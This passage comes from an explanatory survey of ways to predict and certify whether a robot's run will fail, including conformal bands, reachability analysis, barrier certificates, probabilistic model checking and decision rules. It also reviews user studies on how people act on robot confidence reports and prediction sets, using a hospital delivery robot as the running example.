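Testing many policies and picking the boldest one that looks safe would favour policies whose risk happened to be underestimated. Prinster and colleagues prove that with their procedure the average failure rate exceeds the limit by at most a small term, which depends on how smoothly the weights vary with $\beta$ and how much the chosen $\beta$ would change if one recorded run were different. The proof requires exact weights, which take too much computation in practice, so the experiments used approximate weights.

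In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols in a synthetic problem that imitates the design of biological molecules. Without the limit, nearly 80% of its proposals eventually broke the problem's constraints. The method controlled this rate, and with limits above 60%, the search found slightly better sequences, probably because it wasted fewer attempts.

None of the experiments involved a robot that acts over many steps. In a 50-step delivery, the ratios multiply, so a limit on each action would still allow very large weights for the whole run. The guarantee also covers only the combined policy and holds only on average over situations.

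### Records of the disturbances

Sometimes the engineers have no runs of any policy but have records of the kinds of disturbances the robot will face, such as lift waiting times and visitors' movements. If they also have a model of how the robot responds, they can use each record to simulate any policy. This works only if the policy doesn't affect the disturbances.

Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control*, use such records to design a policy and certify it at the same time, without holding any back for calibration. Their algorithm works as follows:

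1. Start with any policy and an empty training set.
2. Replay all records that are not in the training set, and stop if the policy handles every one of them acceptably.
3. Otherwise, add the record with the worst result to the training set, train the policy on that set and return to step 2.

If the algorithm needs only a few of the records for training, the policy's success on the rest is good evidence that it will handle new ones. For example, if 10 of 500 records are used for training, the formula bounds the failure probability at about 4.3%, with 95% confidence. For the bound to hold, the records must be independent and come from one fixed process. The failure probability is an average over the disturbances the robot will meet. The bound applies only to a policy trained in this way, so engineers cannot use it for a policy they have already trained on all the records.

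### A model with limits on every disturbance

*Reachability analysis* computes every state the robot could reach, given a set of start states and limits on the disturbances. If none of these states is unsafe, no run that stays within these limits can fail.

Suppose a robot's distance from the middle of a corridor is $x$. At each step, the policy steers by $a = -0.1x$, and a disturbance $d$ of at most 0.1 in either direction pushes the robot off course. The next position is

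$$x_{t+1} = x_t + a_t + d_t = 0.9\,x_t + d_t.$$

The robot starts at $x_0 = 1$. If every disturbance is $+0.1$, it stays at 1. If every disturbance is $-0.1$, it is at $-1 + 2 \times 0.9^t$ after $t$ steps. These two extremes are the ends of the worst-case range. If the disturbances are instead independent and equally likely to take any value between −0.1 and 0.1, the range that contains 90% of runs is much narrower:

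| Step | Worst case | 90% of runs | Worst case, treating $x$ and $a$ as unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 to 1.00 | 0.81 to 0.99 | 0.80 to 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.18 to 1.00 | 0.41 to 0.77 | −0.02 to 1.20 |
| 10 | −0.30 to 1.00 | 0.14 to 0.55 | −1.25 to 1.94 |
| 50 | −0.99 to 1.00 | −0.21 to 0.22 | −116 to 116 |

After ten steps, the worst-case range is about three times as wide as the 90% range. If the robot had to be on the positive side of the corridor at that point, reachability analysis could not guarantee that it would be, even though well under 1% of runs would fail. But the worst-case range does not assume anything about how often each disturbance occurs, so it would still hold if a sloping floor pushed the robot the same way at every step.

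The last column shows the result of a careless calculation that ignores how $a$ depends on $x$. Since $a$ is always $-0.1x$, their sum is between 0 and 0.9 when $x$ is between 0 and 1. Adding the separate ranges, 0 to 1 for $x$ and −0.1 to 0 for $a$, gives −0.1 to 1 instead. Repeating this small error at every step makes the range useless after 50 steps.

Some looseness of this kind is hard to avoid when the policy is a neural network, because the analysis has to bound the network's output over a whole region of states. Many networks consist of units that output a weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. If 50 units could be either positive or zero somewhere in the region, there are up to $2^{50}$ combinations to consider. Practical tools instead bound the output of each such unit above and below with straight lines, which keeps track of how the action depends on the state. If the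 result is too loose, they split the region and analyse each part separately.

The guarantee covers every disturbance within the limits and holds for each start state in the chosen set, not just on average, so the nurse can apply it to tonight's delivery. However, the engineers have to know how the robot moves and be sure that no disturbance exceeds its limit. This may be realistic for a robot arm in a cage, but in a hospital the worst case includes a visitor who keeps stepping into the robot's path, and few useful policies could avoid every failure in that case.

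### How far verification tools can go

Most tools for verifying neural networks check single decisions. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the example of a robot with an obstacle directly ahead. The tool checks that the policy never chooses to drive forward for any sensor noise within a given limit. Even this check is NP-hard, so the computing time of exact methods can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

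Such a check doesn't show that a whole run is safe, since small errors can build up over many steps. Proving that a whole run is safe requires a model of the environment as well as the network. Marzari and colleagues identify scalability as the main obstacle, because the ranges become looser as the horizon grows and splitting them takes more computing time.

They also report how long it takes to find all the inputs for which a policy chooses an unsafe action. These are results for single decisions by small networks:

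| Task | Method | Share of unsafe inputs found | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | Exact | 100% | 6,352 s |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | PREMAP (approximate) | 90.8% | 12.8 s |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | RF-ProVe (probabilistic) | 90.5% | 0.3 s |
| Lunar lander | PREMAP (approximate) | 75.1% | 85 s |
| Lunar lander | RF-ProVe (probabilistic) | 75.6% | 59 s |

The approximate methods are fast enough to use often, but they miss some of the unsafe inputs. An engineer could use the regions these methods find to collect more training data, but not to conclude that everything outside those regions is safe.

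Two annual competitions track the progress of verification tools. One, VNN-COMP, compares how fast tools verify neural networks and how well they scale on the same hardware (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The other, ARCH-COMP, has a category for neural networks that control a machine over time. *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024) reports that some tools were up to ten times faster than the year before. In 2026, four tools competed on 12 benchmarks in this category.

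Policies that act on camera images are much harder to verify, because the set of possible images is enormous and a model of the surroundings would have to predict what the camera will show. Marzari and colleagues add that existing methods struggle with transformers, the type of network that most vision-language-action models use. A user of such a policy is unlikely to get a worst-case guarantee for a whole run soon.

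### A model with probabilities

If engineers know how likely each next state is, they can calculate the probability of failure instead of the worst case. *Probabilistic model checking* does this for every state in a finite model. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of requiring that a robot not reach an unsafe position within 30 steps.

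The calculation works backwards from the end of the run. Let $r_h(s)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ reaches an unsafe state within $h$ steps of state $s$. It is always 1 if $s$ is unsafe. Otherwise, $r_0(s) = 0$ and

$$r_h(s) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\; r_{h-1}(s').$$

Take a delivery model with three states, in which getting stuck counts as a failure:

| Current state | Next: clear | Next: crowded | Next: stuck |
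|---|---|---|---|
| Clear corridor | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| Crowded corridor | 50% | 48% | 2% |
| Stuck | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The risk within one step is 0 from a clear corridor and 2% from a crowded one. Within two steps, it is $0.05 \times 2\% = 0.1\%$ from a clear corridor and $0.48 \times 2\% + 2\% = 2.96\%$ from a crowded one. After 50 rounds, the risks are 8.1% and 11.4%. The nurse's break-even point is 10%, so the robot is worth starting from a clear corridor but not from a crowded one.

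This result has no sampling error, unlike a count of simulated runs. It also applies to the specific start state, whereas conformal prediction needs further assumptions to give a guarantee for a specific start state. But it depends entirely on the model. If the probability of getting stuck in a crowded corridor were 3% at each step instead of 2%, the 50-step risk from a clear corridor would be 11.8%, and the nurse should carry the item by hand.

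Rieder and colleagues calculate the lowest risk that any policy could achieve from each state. They use it to build a *shield*, which blocks actions that would make the risk too high. For the GO decision, however, the nurse needs the risk of the policy that will run, which can be much higher.

Programs such as PRISM and Storm can do these calculations, but the number of states grows quickly with the number of features. A robot whose state has ten features with ten possible values each has 10 billion states, and the engineers would have to run the policy's network on every one. Shields can use a smaller model that includes only what matters for safety. Using a smaller model is harder for a learned policy, because the policy's actions may depend on features that the model leaves out.

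### Barrier certificates

A *barrier certificate* is a function of the state that proves a limit on risk without calculating the whole future. For a fixed horizon, the engineers look for a function $B$ that is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and rises by at most $c$ per step on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[B(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t = s\right] \le B(s) + c.$$

The probability of reaching an unsafe state within $H$ steps is then at most $B(s_0) + cH$.

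In the three-state model, let $B$ be 0 for a clear corridor, 0.035 for a crowded one and 1 for stuck. From a clear corridor, the average next value is $0.05 \times 0.035 \approx 0.0018$. From a crowded one, it is $0.48 \times 0.035 + 0.02 \approx 0.037$, which is again an increase of about 0.0018. With $c$ at about this value, the bounds over 50 steps are close to the exact risks:

| Start state | Exact risk | Bound from the certificate |
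|---|---|---|
| Clear corridor | 8.1% | 8.8% |
| Crowded corridor | 11.4% | 12.3% |

Other certificates give worst-case guarantees. For the robot that steers towards the middle of the corridor, let $v(x) = 1 - |x|$. Since the next position is at most $0.9|x| + 0.1$ from the middle,

$$v(x_{t+1}) \ge 1 - 0.9|x_t| - 0.1 = 0.9\,v(x_t).$$

If $v$ is at least zero now, it will be at least zero at every later step, so the robot never gets more than 1 unit from the middle. The certificate proves less about any particular step than reachability analysis does, because it gives the same limits at every step.

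Checking a certificate means verifying that one condition holds in every state, but finding a certificate can be difficult. When engineers train a second neural network to serve as the certificate, they have to verify that network too. Marzari and colleagues conclude that such methods shift the burden of verification without removing it.

### When the probabilities are unknown

Barrier certificates usually require worst-case limits on disturbances or a known distribution of them. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) shows how to use a sample of disturbances instead. Engineers must know exactly how the system responds to a disturbance and the full range of possible disturbances, but they don't need to know how likely each one is.

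The method rests on a theorem about systems that have to stay within a bounded safe region forever. This has a positive probability from some start state only if the safe region contains an *invariant set*, which no possible disturbance can push the system out of. Any sequence of disturbances that is possible will eventually occur if the system runs forever. The method therefore has two parts:

1. Find an invariant set with a worst-case barrier certificate.
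2. Use the sampled disturbances to find a second function, which shows that the system probably reaches the invariant set within $K$ steps without leaving the safe region.

If each step goes as required with a probability of at least $1-\epsilon$, the system reaches the set safely, and then stays safe forever, with a probability of at least $(1-\epsilon)^K$. For a function with $m$ adjustable coefficients and a confidence of $1-\alpha$, the number of sampled disturbances has to be at least

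$$\frac{2}{\epsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + m\right).$$

With $\epsilon = 3\%$, 99.9% confidence and 15 coefficients, the guarantee requires 1,461 samples. The safety probability is then at least 97% for start states that need one step to reach the set, 86% for five steps and 63% for 15. The nurse needs at least 90%, so only states within three steps of the set would qualify. Allowing 50 steps would require an $\epsilon$ of about 0.2%, and therefore about 22,000 samples.

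Wu and colleagues tested the method on nine systems. These are the shares of the safe region that they could certify in four of them:

| System | Safe in every case | Safe forever with at least 80% probability | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 10.0% | 42.8% | 247 s |
| Example 2 (two interacting species) | 66.9% | 88.9% | 621 s |
| Example 4 | 29.9% | 57.0% | 975 s |
| Example 9 (six dimensions) | 6.5% | 19.1% | 519 s |

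Accepting some risk greatly enlarged the certified region, especially where the invariant set was small. In Example 1, an earlier method by the same group certified almost the whole safe region, but only for a fixed number of steps, and its bound fell towards zero beyond 100 steps. From one start state, the new method guaranteed at least a 94% probability of staying safe forever.

The guarantee covers every start state in the certified region, but there is a small chance that it is wrong because the sample was misleading. The implementation also requires the system's equations to be polynomials, which excludes a robot controlled by an ordinary neural network, and the largest system had six dimensions. Finally, the method assumes that disturbances are independent from one step to the next, but a corridor that is crowded at one step is usually still crowded at the next.

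### Only demonstrations

Many robot policies learn by imitating people, and their users have neither a model of the surroundings nor runs of the finished policy. For this situation, Ahmed, Akash and Begum (2026) propose an "execution guarantee" in *To Do or Not to Do*, which is meant to ensure that a camera-guided policy achieves its best possible success rate whenever it runs within a region of positions.

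The software builds the region from the demonstrations:

1. It shifts and rotates the demonstrated positions of the robot's hand to get many candidate positions nearby.
2. For each candidate, it checks whether the camera could see the target object.
3. It generates the image that the camera would record there, and checks whether the policy's own vision network represents it similarly to images from the demonstrations.
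4. It keeps the positions that pass both checks.

While the policy runs, a recovery controller adjusts its actions as little as possible to keep the hand inside the region. According to a 1942 theorem by Nagumo, the hand stays inside as long as its velocity at the edge points inwards or along the edge. A robot that can move its hand in any direction can always meet this condition, so the controller can keep the hand inside if the region's boundary is accurate.

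However, a robot could stay inside the region and still not finish the task. It could hover over an object forever, or recognise the object and then fail to grasp it. Ahmed and colleagues argue that a policy that can see and recognise its target will reach it, but they do not prove this, and they acknowledge that their method does not model whether a grasp is feasible.

They tested the method with two policies on a real robot arm that had to pick up a piece of candy and put it in a bin. In some trials, other pieces of candy lay nearby. In another test, they changed the conditions with new start positions, disturbances during the run and unfamiliar objects. These are the success rates on the real robot:

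| Conditions | Policy alone | With recovery controller |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 50–70% | 82–87% |
| Changed | 42–58% | 79–84% |

The recovery controller clearly helped, particularly when conditions changed, but with a success rate of about 85%, roughly one run in seven failed despite the guarantee. With the nurse's stakes, a 15% failure rate would mean an average loss of 5 units per run. The true failure rate could also be higher than the trials suggest. In the cluttered scene, one policy with the recovery controller failed in seven of 50 trials, which gives an exact binomial upper bound of about 25% on its failure rate at 95% confidence.

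The guarantee is also hard to use for a decision because it is defined relative to the policy's best success rate, without stating that rate. Ahmed and colleagues used the best rate observed without recovery as the reference, but the same policies did much better with recovery, so the reference was not the highest rate the policies could achieve. A user therefore can't calculate the expected gain from a guarantee that the policy will match its best rate.

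The region is also specific to one target and relies on the assumption that nothing blocks the view except what blocked it in the demonstrations. A hospital could still use the region by starting the robot only from positions inside it. It would have to record some of those runs, with the recovery controller switched on, to find their failure rate.

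## Choosing whether to run, and what a guarantee is worth

Suppose the nurse now has a failure probability for tonight's delivery, a range of likely costs, or both. The decision still depends on whether the nurse wants the best average over many deliveries or protection against a bad outcome on each one.

### Deciding from a probability

With a calibrated failure probability $p$, the nurse can compare expected gains. If the only alternative is to carry the item by hand, starting the robot has the higher expected gain whenever $p$ is below the break-even point of 10%.

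The same method works with more options. Suppose a porter could walk beside the robot and help when it gets stuck. A successful run would then save only 2 units, because it takes up the porter's time, but a failed run would lose only 10. These are the expected gains:

| Failure probability | Robot alone | Robot with porter | By hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +5 | +1.4 | 0 |
| 12% | −2 | +0.6 | 0 |
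| 20% | −10 | −0.4 | 0 |

The robot should go alone if $p$ is below about 9%, go with the porter if $p$ is between 9% and 17%, and stay put otherwise.

*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) cites a result that supports this method. If a forecast is calibrated, acting as if it were correct gives at least as high an expected gain as any other rule based on the forecast alone.

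### Deciding from an interval

A 90% band with an upper limit of 43 doesn't give the probability of a cost above 40, so the nurse can't use it to calculate an expected gain.

If the upper limit were 38 and the guarantee held for this start state, the failure probability would be at most 10% and the expected gain at least zero. This suggests running the robot if the worst end of the band is acceptable.

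The general version is the *max-min rule*. For each action $a$, the user finds the worst outcome $y$ in the prediction set $C(s_0)$, then picks the action whose worst outcome is best:

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a}\; \min_{y \in C(s_0)} u(a, y),$$

where $u(a,y)$ is the gain from action $a$ if the outcome is $y$. With an upper limit of 38, the worst results are +10 for the robot alone, +2 with the porter and 0 by hand, so the robot goes alone. With an upper limit of 43, they are −90, −10 and 0, so the nurse carries the item. The max-min rule never uses the porter, even when the failure probability is 12% and the porter would be the best choice on average.

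### Prediction sets for cautious users

Kiyani and colleagues show that the max-min rule is nevertheless the right one for a certain kind of cautious user. This user wants to be able to say before each run, "I will gain at least this much", and to be right in at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of runs. If $\nu(s)$ is the promised minimum from start state $s$ and $a(s)$ is the chosen action, the user's problem is

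$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}[\nu(S)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr\left(u(a(S), Y) \ge \nu(S)\right) \ge 1-\delta.$$

In finance, the largest minimum that holds with a given probability is called the *value at risk*.

They prove that the max-min rule gives the best promise in the worst case when the user knows only that the prediction sets have coverage of at least $1-\delta$, with $\delta$ below 50%. The worst case here is the least favourable distribution consistent with that coverage. They also prove that a user who knew the full distribution of outcomes could do no better than to apply the max-min rule to a well-designed set. Prediction sets can therefore carry all the information this user needs.

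The best sets for this purpose have more coverage in the start states where extra coverage most improves the promised minimum, and less in others. They are not necessarily the narrowest sets. The Risk-Averse Calibration (RAC) algorithm builds them from any model's estimated probabilities by tuning one number on calibration data. Its guarantee is marginal and requires exchangeable data. The user also has to specify the gain for every combination of action and outcome.

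Kiyani and colleagues tested RAC on chest X-rays from patients who were healthy or had pneumonia, COVID-19 or lung opacity. The possible actions were to do nothing, give antibiotics, quarantine the patient or order more tests. A method that used calibrated probabilities to choose the action with the highest expected gain had the best average result, but it chose to do nothing for over 60% of COVID-19 patients. With an error rate of 2%, RAC reduced this to below 10%, and the average gain fell by less than 5%.

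In a film-recommendation test, RAC with an error rate of 5% recommended 75% fewer films that the user disliked, but the average gain fell by 15%.

The X-ray result depends partly on the chosen gains. Doing nothing for a COVID-19 patient had a gain of 0, and the correct treatment had a gain of 10. If 0 is far too high for a missed case, the hospital could use a large negative gain instead, and the expected-gain rule would then miss fewer cases too.

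### A cautious rule that starts too many runs

The value-at-risk rule can also be less cautious than it sounds. Take the easy and hard starts, which fail in 2.5% and 40% of runs and make up 80% and 20% of requests. Every delivery that the robot starts can carry a promise of +10, and every delivery by hand a promise of 0. To maximise the average promise, the rule starts as many deliveries as the error rate allows, beginning with the easy ones:

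| Error rate | Easy starts run | Hard starts run | Average gain per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 5% | 100% | 37.5% | 3.75 |
| 2% | 100% | 0% | 6 |

At an error rate of 10%, the rule starts the robot every time, although each hard start loses 30 units on average. The guarantee of +10 holds in 90% of runs, but the rule doesn't take into account how much the other 10% lose, so its decisions would be the same if a failed run lost 900 units instead of 90.

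To exclude hard starts, the nurse would need a limit on the failure rate for runs started from each group. Kiyani and colleagues explain that their theory extends to guarantees for groups of cases, but they leave guarantees for each chosen action to future work.

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) is more sceptical about prediction sets. It argues that the best way to use a calibrated probability is clear, but the best way to use a conformal set is underdefined. The two papers are compatible, because Kiyani and colleagues' result applies to users who want to maximise value at risk and have no information beyond the set. The result does not cover a nurse who cares about the average gain, or one who knows that a lift has just broken down.

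### The value of knowing the start state

The *value of information* is the expected gain from the best decisions with the information, minus the expected gain from the best decisions without it. With the easy and hard starts, the nurse has these options:

| Rule | Calculation | Average gain per request |
|---|---|---|
| Never run | | 0 |
| Always run | $0.8 \times 7.5 - 0.2 \times 30$ | 0 |
| Run only from easy starts | $0.8 \times 7.5$ | 6 |

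A guarantee that 90% of all runs will succeed doesn't help the nurse decide here, because the average gain is zero whether the robot always runs or never does. Knowing whether tonight's start is easy or hard is worth 6 units per request. If the nurse could find out by phoning the other ward, the call would be worth making as long as its downside was less than 6 units.

Most sources of information are imperfect. Let $f$ be the fraction of easy starts that a check wrongly labels hard, and $m$ the fraction of hard starts that it wrongly labels easy. A nurse who starts the robot only when the label is "easy" gains an average of

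$$6(1-f) - 6m = 6\,(1 - f - m).$$

A check that mislabels 10% of easy starts and 20% of hard ones is therefore worth 4.2 units per request. If $f$ and $m$ add up to 1, as they do when the labels are random, the check is worth nothing.

A conformal band can act as such a check because its upper limit is below 40 for some start states and above 40 for others. The nurse needs this variation to choose between requests. A band with the same upper limit for every start state would have the same marginal guarantee but would give the nurse no reason to treat any two requests differently.

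A marginal guarantee is more useful when a hospital has to decide whether to use a robot at all. Suppose a new robot is equally likely to have an average failure rate of 4% or 24%, and nobody can tell easy starts from hard ones. Using it untested would lose an average of 4 units per request, so the hospital would do better without it. If recorded runs show which rate is correct, the hospital can use the robot if the rate is 4% and reject it otherwise. It then has a 50% chance of gaining 6 units per request and a 50% chance of gaining nothing, for an average gain of 3.

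The hospital would lose about 800 units by collecting 199 runs at an average loss of 4 units each. It would recover this after about 265 further requests, which would take less than six days at 50 deliveries a day.

### A guarantee or a sharper forecast

Suppose the robot's maker supplies a forecaster that is meant to separate easy starts from hard ones perfectly, but nobody has checked it against the hospital's runs. If it doesn't work, it labels every start easy. The alternative is a conformal band that the engineers calibrated separately for easy and hard starts. The band is wide, so its upper limit is below 40 for only half of the easy starts and none of the hard ones.

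The better choice depends on how much a failure costs:

| Loss from a failed run | Forecaster works | Forecaster doesn't work | Wide band | Confidence needed to prefer the forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | +6 | 0 | +3 | 50% |
| 190 | +4 | −10 | +2 | 86% |

The first three columns of gains are averages per request. When a failed run loses 90 units, the nurse should prefer the forecaster if the forecaster is more likely than not to work. When a failed run loses 190 units, the nurse should be at least 86% sure that it works. A guarantee is therefore worth most when failures cause large losses and the forecaster has no track record.

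Once the hospital has enough recorded runs, the engineers can use the forecaster as the model inside conformal prediction, so the hospital doesn't have to choose between the two.

A band's width matters only in relation to the limit of 40. The nurse can act on a band from 5 to 39 because all of it is below 40, whereas a much narrower band from 39 to 42 leaves open whether the delivery will fail. If the band's upper end is above 40 for every start state, a nurse following the max-min rule never starts the robot, and the guarantee is worth nothing for this decision.

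Accepting a higher error rate would narrow the bands, but at 20% an upper limit below 40 would no longer keep the failure rate under the break-even point. A better option would be to measure something that explains why costs vary, such as the current waiting time for the lift.

### How people use a robot's report

These calculations assume that the nurse uses the information correctly. Several experiments have tested how people use a robot's assessment of its own chances of success.

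Israelsen and colleagues describe the study that comes closest to the GO decision, with 255 people recruited online. Participants saw randomly generated maps for the doughnut truck and authorised or cancelled each delivery. They earned money for successful deliveries, lost a lot for authorising one that ended in capture, and lost a little for cancelling. Some saw a report on the expected outcome, a report on the quality of the truck's planning, or both, while a control group saw neither. The group with both reports completed significantly more deliveries on average than the other groups. That group trusted the truck only slightly more, which Israelsen and colleagues interpret as a sign of reasonable expectations, since the task was difficult.

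Conlon and colleagues found fewer failures when participants saw a crater robot's confidence reports. The stakes were much lower than the nurse's. Participants began each task with 5 points, lost all of them if the robot failed and lost 3 if they aborted, so letting the robot drive was better than aborting if its failure probability was below 60%.

Their experiment also produced evidence of overtrust. Some participants received randomly chosen confidence reports but still tended to follow them, taking control when the reported confidence was low and letting the robot drive when it was high. Nobody had told them that the reports might be meaningless, and they had only a few tasks in which to find out. A nurse with a new robot would be in a similar position, so a badly calibrated report could do harm.

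In their online study, *‘I’m Confident This Will End Poorly’*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) also report better performance, better choices about when to let the robot drive, and increased trust.

There is much less evidence about reports that change during a run. In *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, a supervisor had to take over when an obstacle blocked a real robot's path. The supervisor was the paper's first author, so this was a demonstration, although Israelsen and colleagues list it among the studies with human participants. *Evaluating a Competency-Aware Robot for an Autonomous Exploration Mission* describes an experiment in which 21 people worked with a real robot that updated its predictions during the task, but gives no results.

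### How people use success rates

Many robot developers publish success rates, so a nurse may well see one before a run. *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how non-experts use them. The researchers recruited 112 people online and analysed the answers of 101. Each participant judged 16 household tasks, such as putting a bottle in a fridge, then watched a video of a robot attempting each one. The researchers chose successful and failed videos in proportion to the robot's real success rate on the task.

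Before each video, participants saw up to four kinds of information: an estimated success rate for the task, the most likely way of failing, and the same two facts about a similar task. Only the estimated success rate significantly improved their predictions, and with it they were right 61.9% of the time. The robots succeeded in about 66% of attempts on average, so always predicting success would have been right slightly more often.

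The comparison is a little unfair to the participants, because the researchers inferred yes-or-no predictions from confidence ratings and counted neutral answers as predictions of failure.

Participants also seemed overconfident, which Sheidlower and colleagues describe as a possible miscalibration. When participants were most confident that the robot would succeed, its average estimated success rate was only about 76%. A nurse who started the robot at that success rate would lose 14 units per run.

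They also asked 14 people who had watched a real robot put soup cans on a shelf what else they would want to know. One wanted to know whether a failure would damage anything or hurt anyone, and another worried about a can falling on a tiled floor. A nurse needs to know what harm a failure could do to work out the break-even point, and a success rate doesn't include that information.

People may also turn a robot down for reasons unrelated to its success rate. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) fitted a statistical model to participants' choices between sending a robot and delivering manually. It estimated these probabilities of sending the robot:

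| Delivery | High trust | Low trust |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 100% | 51% |
| Complex | 91% | 46% |

The robot was equally successful in simple and complex deliveries, but participants sent it less often on complex ones. A separate success rate for complex deliveries might have corrected this.

### How people use prediction sets

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, ran a randomised trial of conformal prediction with 450 people, then further tests with 150. Participants had to identify an object in a photo shown for 0.22 seconds, the emotion in an online comment, or the type of thing a name referred to. One group worked without help, another saw the model's three most likely answers, and a third saw a conformal set, which was small when the model was confident and larger when it wasn't. The researchers gave both kinds of set the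 same coverage and told participants what it was.

| Task | Stated coverage | Average answers per conformal set | Participants' answers that came from the set | Accuracy gain over three-answer lists (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 94% | 1.7 | 95% | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 92% | 2.5 | 92% | 0.4 |
| Names | 98% | 1.8 | 99% | 0.7 |

Conformal sets improved people's accuracy in all three tasks, compared with both the three-answer lists and no help, but did not consistently make them faster. Smaller sets seemed to help more. When a less efficient method raised the average size of the emotion sets from 2.5 to 2.8, accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%.

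However, the model alone did better than people with conformal sets on two of the three tasks. On the emotion task, the model's top answer was right 67.2% of the time. The trial is therefore good evidence that conformal sets help people when they make the final decision, but not that people should always make it.

On average, participants chose an answer from the conformal set about as often as the stated coverage would suggest, so their trust seemed well judged overall. But for objects that the model recognised poorly, such as bandages and batteries, people with conformal sets tended to do worse than people without help.

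One possible explanation is that participants took the stated 94% to apply to every photo, when coverage may have been lower for those objects. Cresswell and colleagues did not ask participants how they understood the coverage, so the trial can't show whether this happened. A nurse could make the same mistake by applying a 90% marginal guarantee to a crowded corridor.

None of these experiments gave people an interval for a whole trajectory, so it is unknown whether a band like SQBOX's would improve decisions about whether to start a robot. Cresswell and colleagues tested only choices from a list and suggest numerical predictions and time series as future work.

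Researchers could test for the misreading by telling participants that 90% of all deliveries stay inside their bands, showing them a crowded corridor, and asking how many of 100 deliveries from there would stay inside. If most people answered 90 even after seeing that crowded corridors had caused most past misses, the display would need to change. A hospital with enough records could instead show the nurse the rate for similar starts, for example "60 of the last 100 deliveries from crowded corridors stayed within the limit".

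### Comparing the four methods

These are the main differences between the ways of predicting a run:

| | Point prediction | Simulated runs | Conformal band | Proof from a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Runs with known outcomes | A simulator, plus real trials to check it | About 1,000 recorded runs of the same policy | A model of the robot and its surroundings |
| Main assumption | The forecast is calibrated where the robot works | The simulator matches reality | The next run is exchangeable with the recorded ones | The model is correct |
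| Scope | This start state, one target | This start state, any target | All steps, on average over start states | Every start state and step that the model covers |
| Cost per decision | Under a second | Seconds to many minutes | Very little after calibration | Minutes to hours, and often impossible for camera-based policies |
| Typical error | Overconfidence | Failure rate too low | Too many misses from hard starts | Limits too loose to use, or a hazard missing from the model |

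Simulation can be too slow for urgent deliveries. The nurse's 200 runs would take about 15 minutes at the speed of the detailed simulator in the event-triggered experiments, unless the hospital ran many at once. Israelsen and colleagues also say that simulated forecasts are much harder to obtain for policies trained without a model of their surroundings.

Proofs take human work as well as computing time. Someone has to translate a requirement such as "don't block the corridor" into precise logic, which Israelsen and colleagues note is difficult for typical users and even for designers. They see proofs and statistical self-assessments as complementary. For example, a hospital could prove that the emergency brake always stops the robot within a certain distance, and use recorded runs to estimate how often deliveries fail for other reasons.
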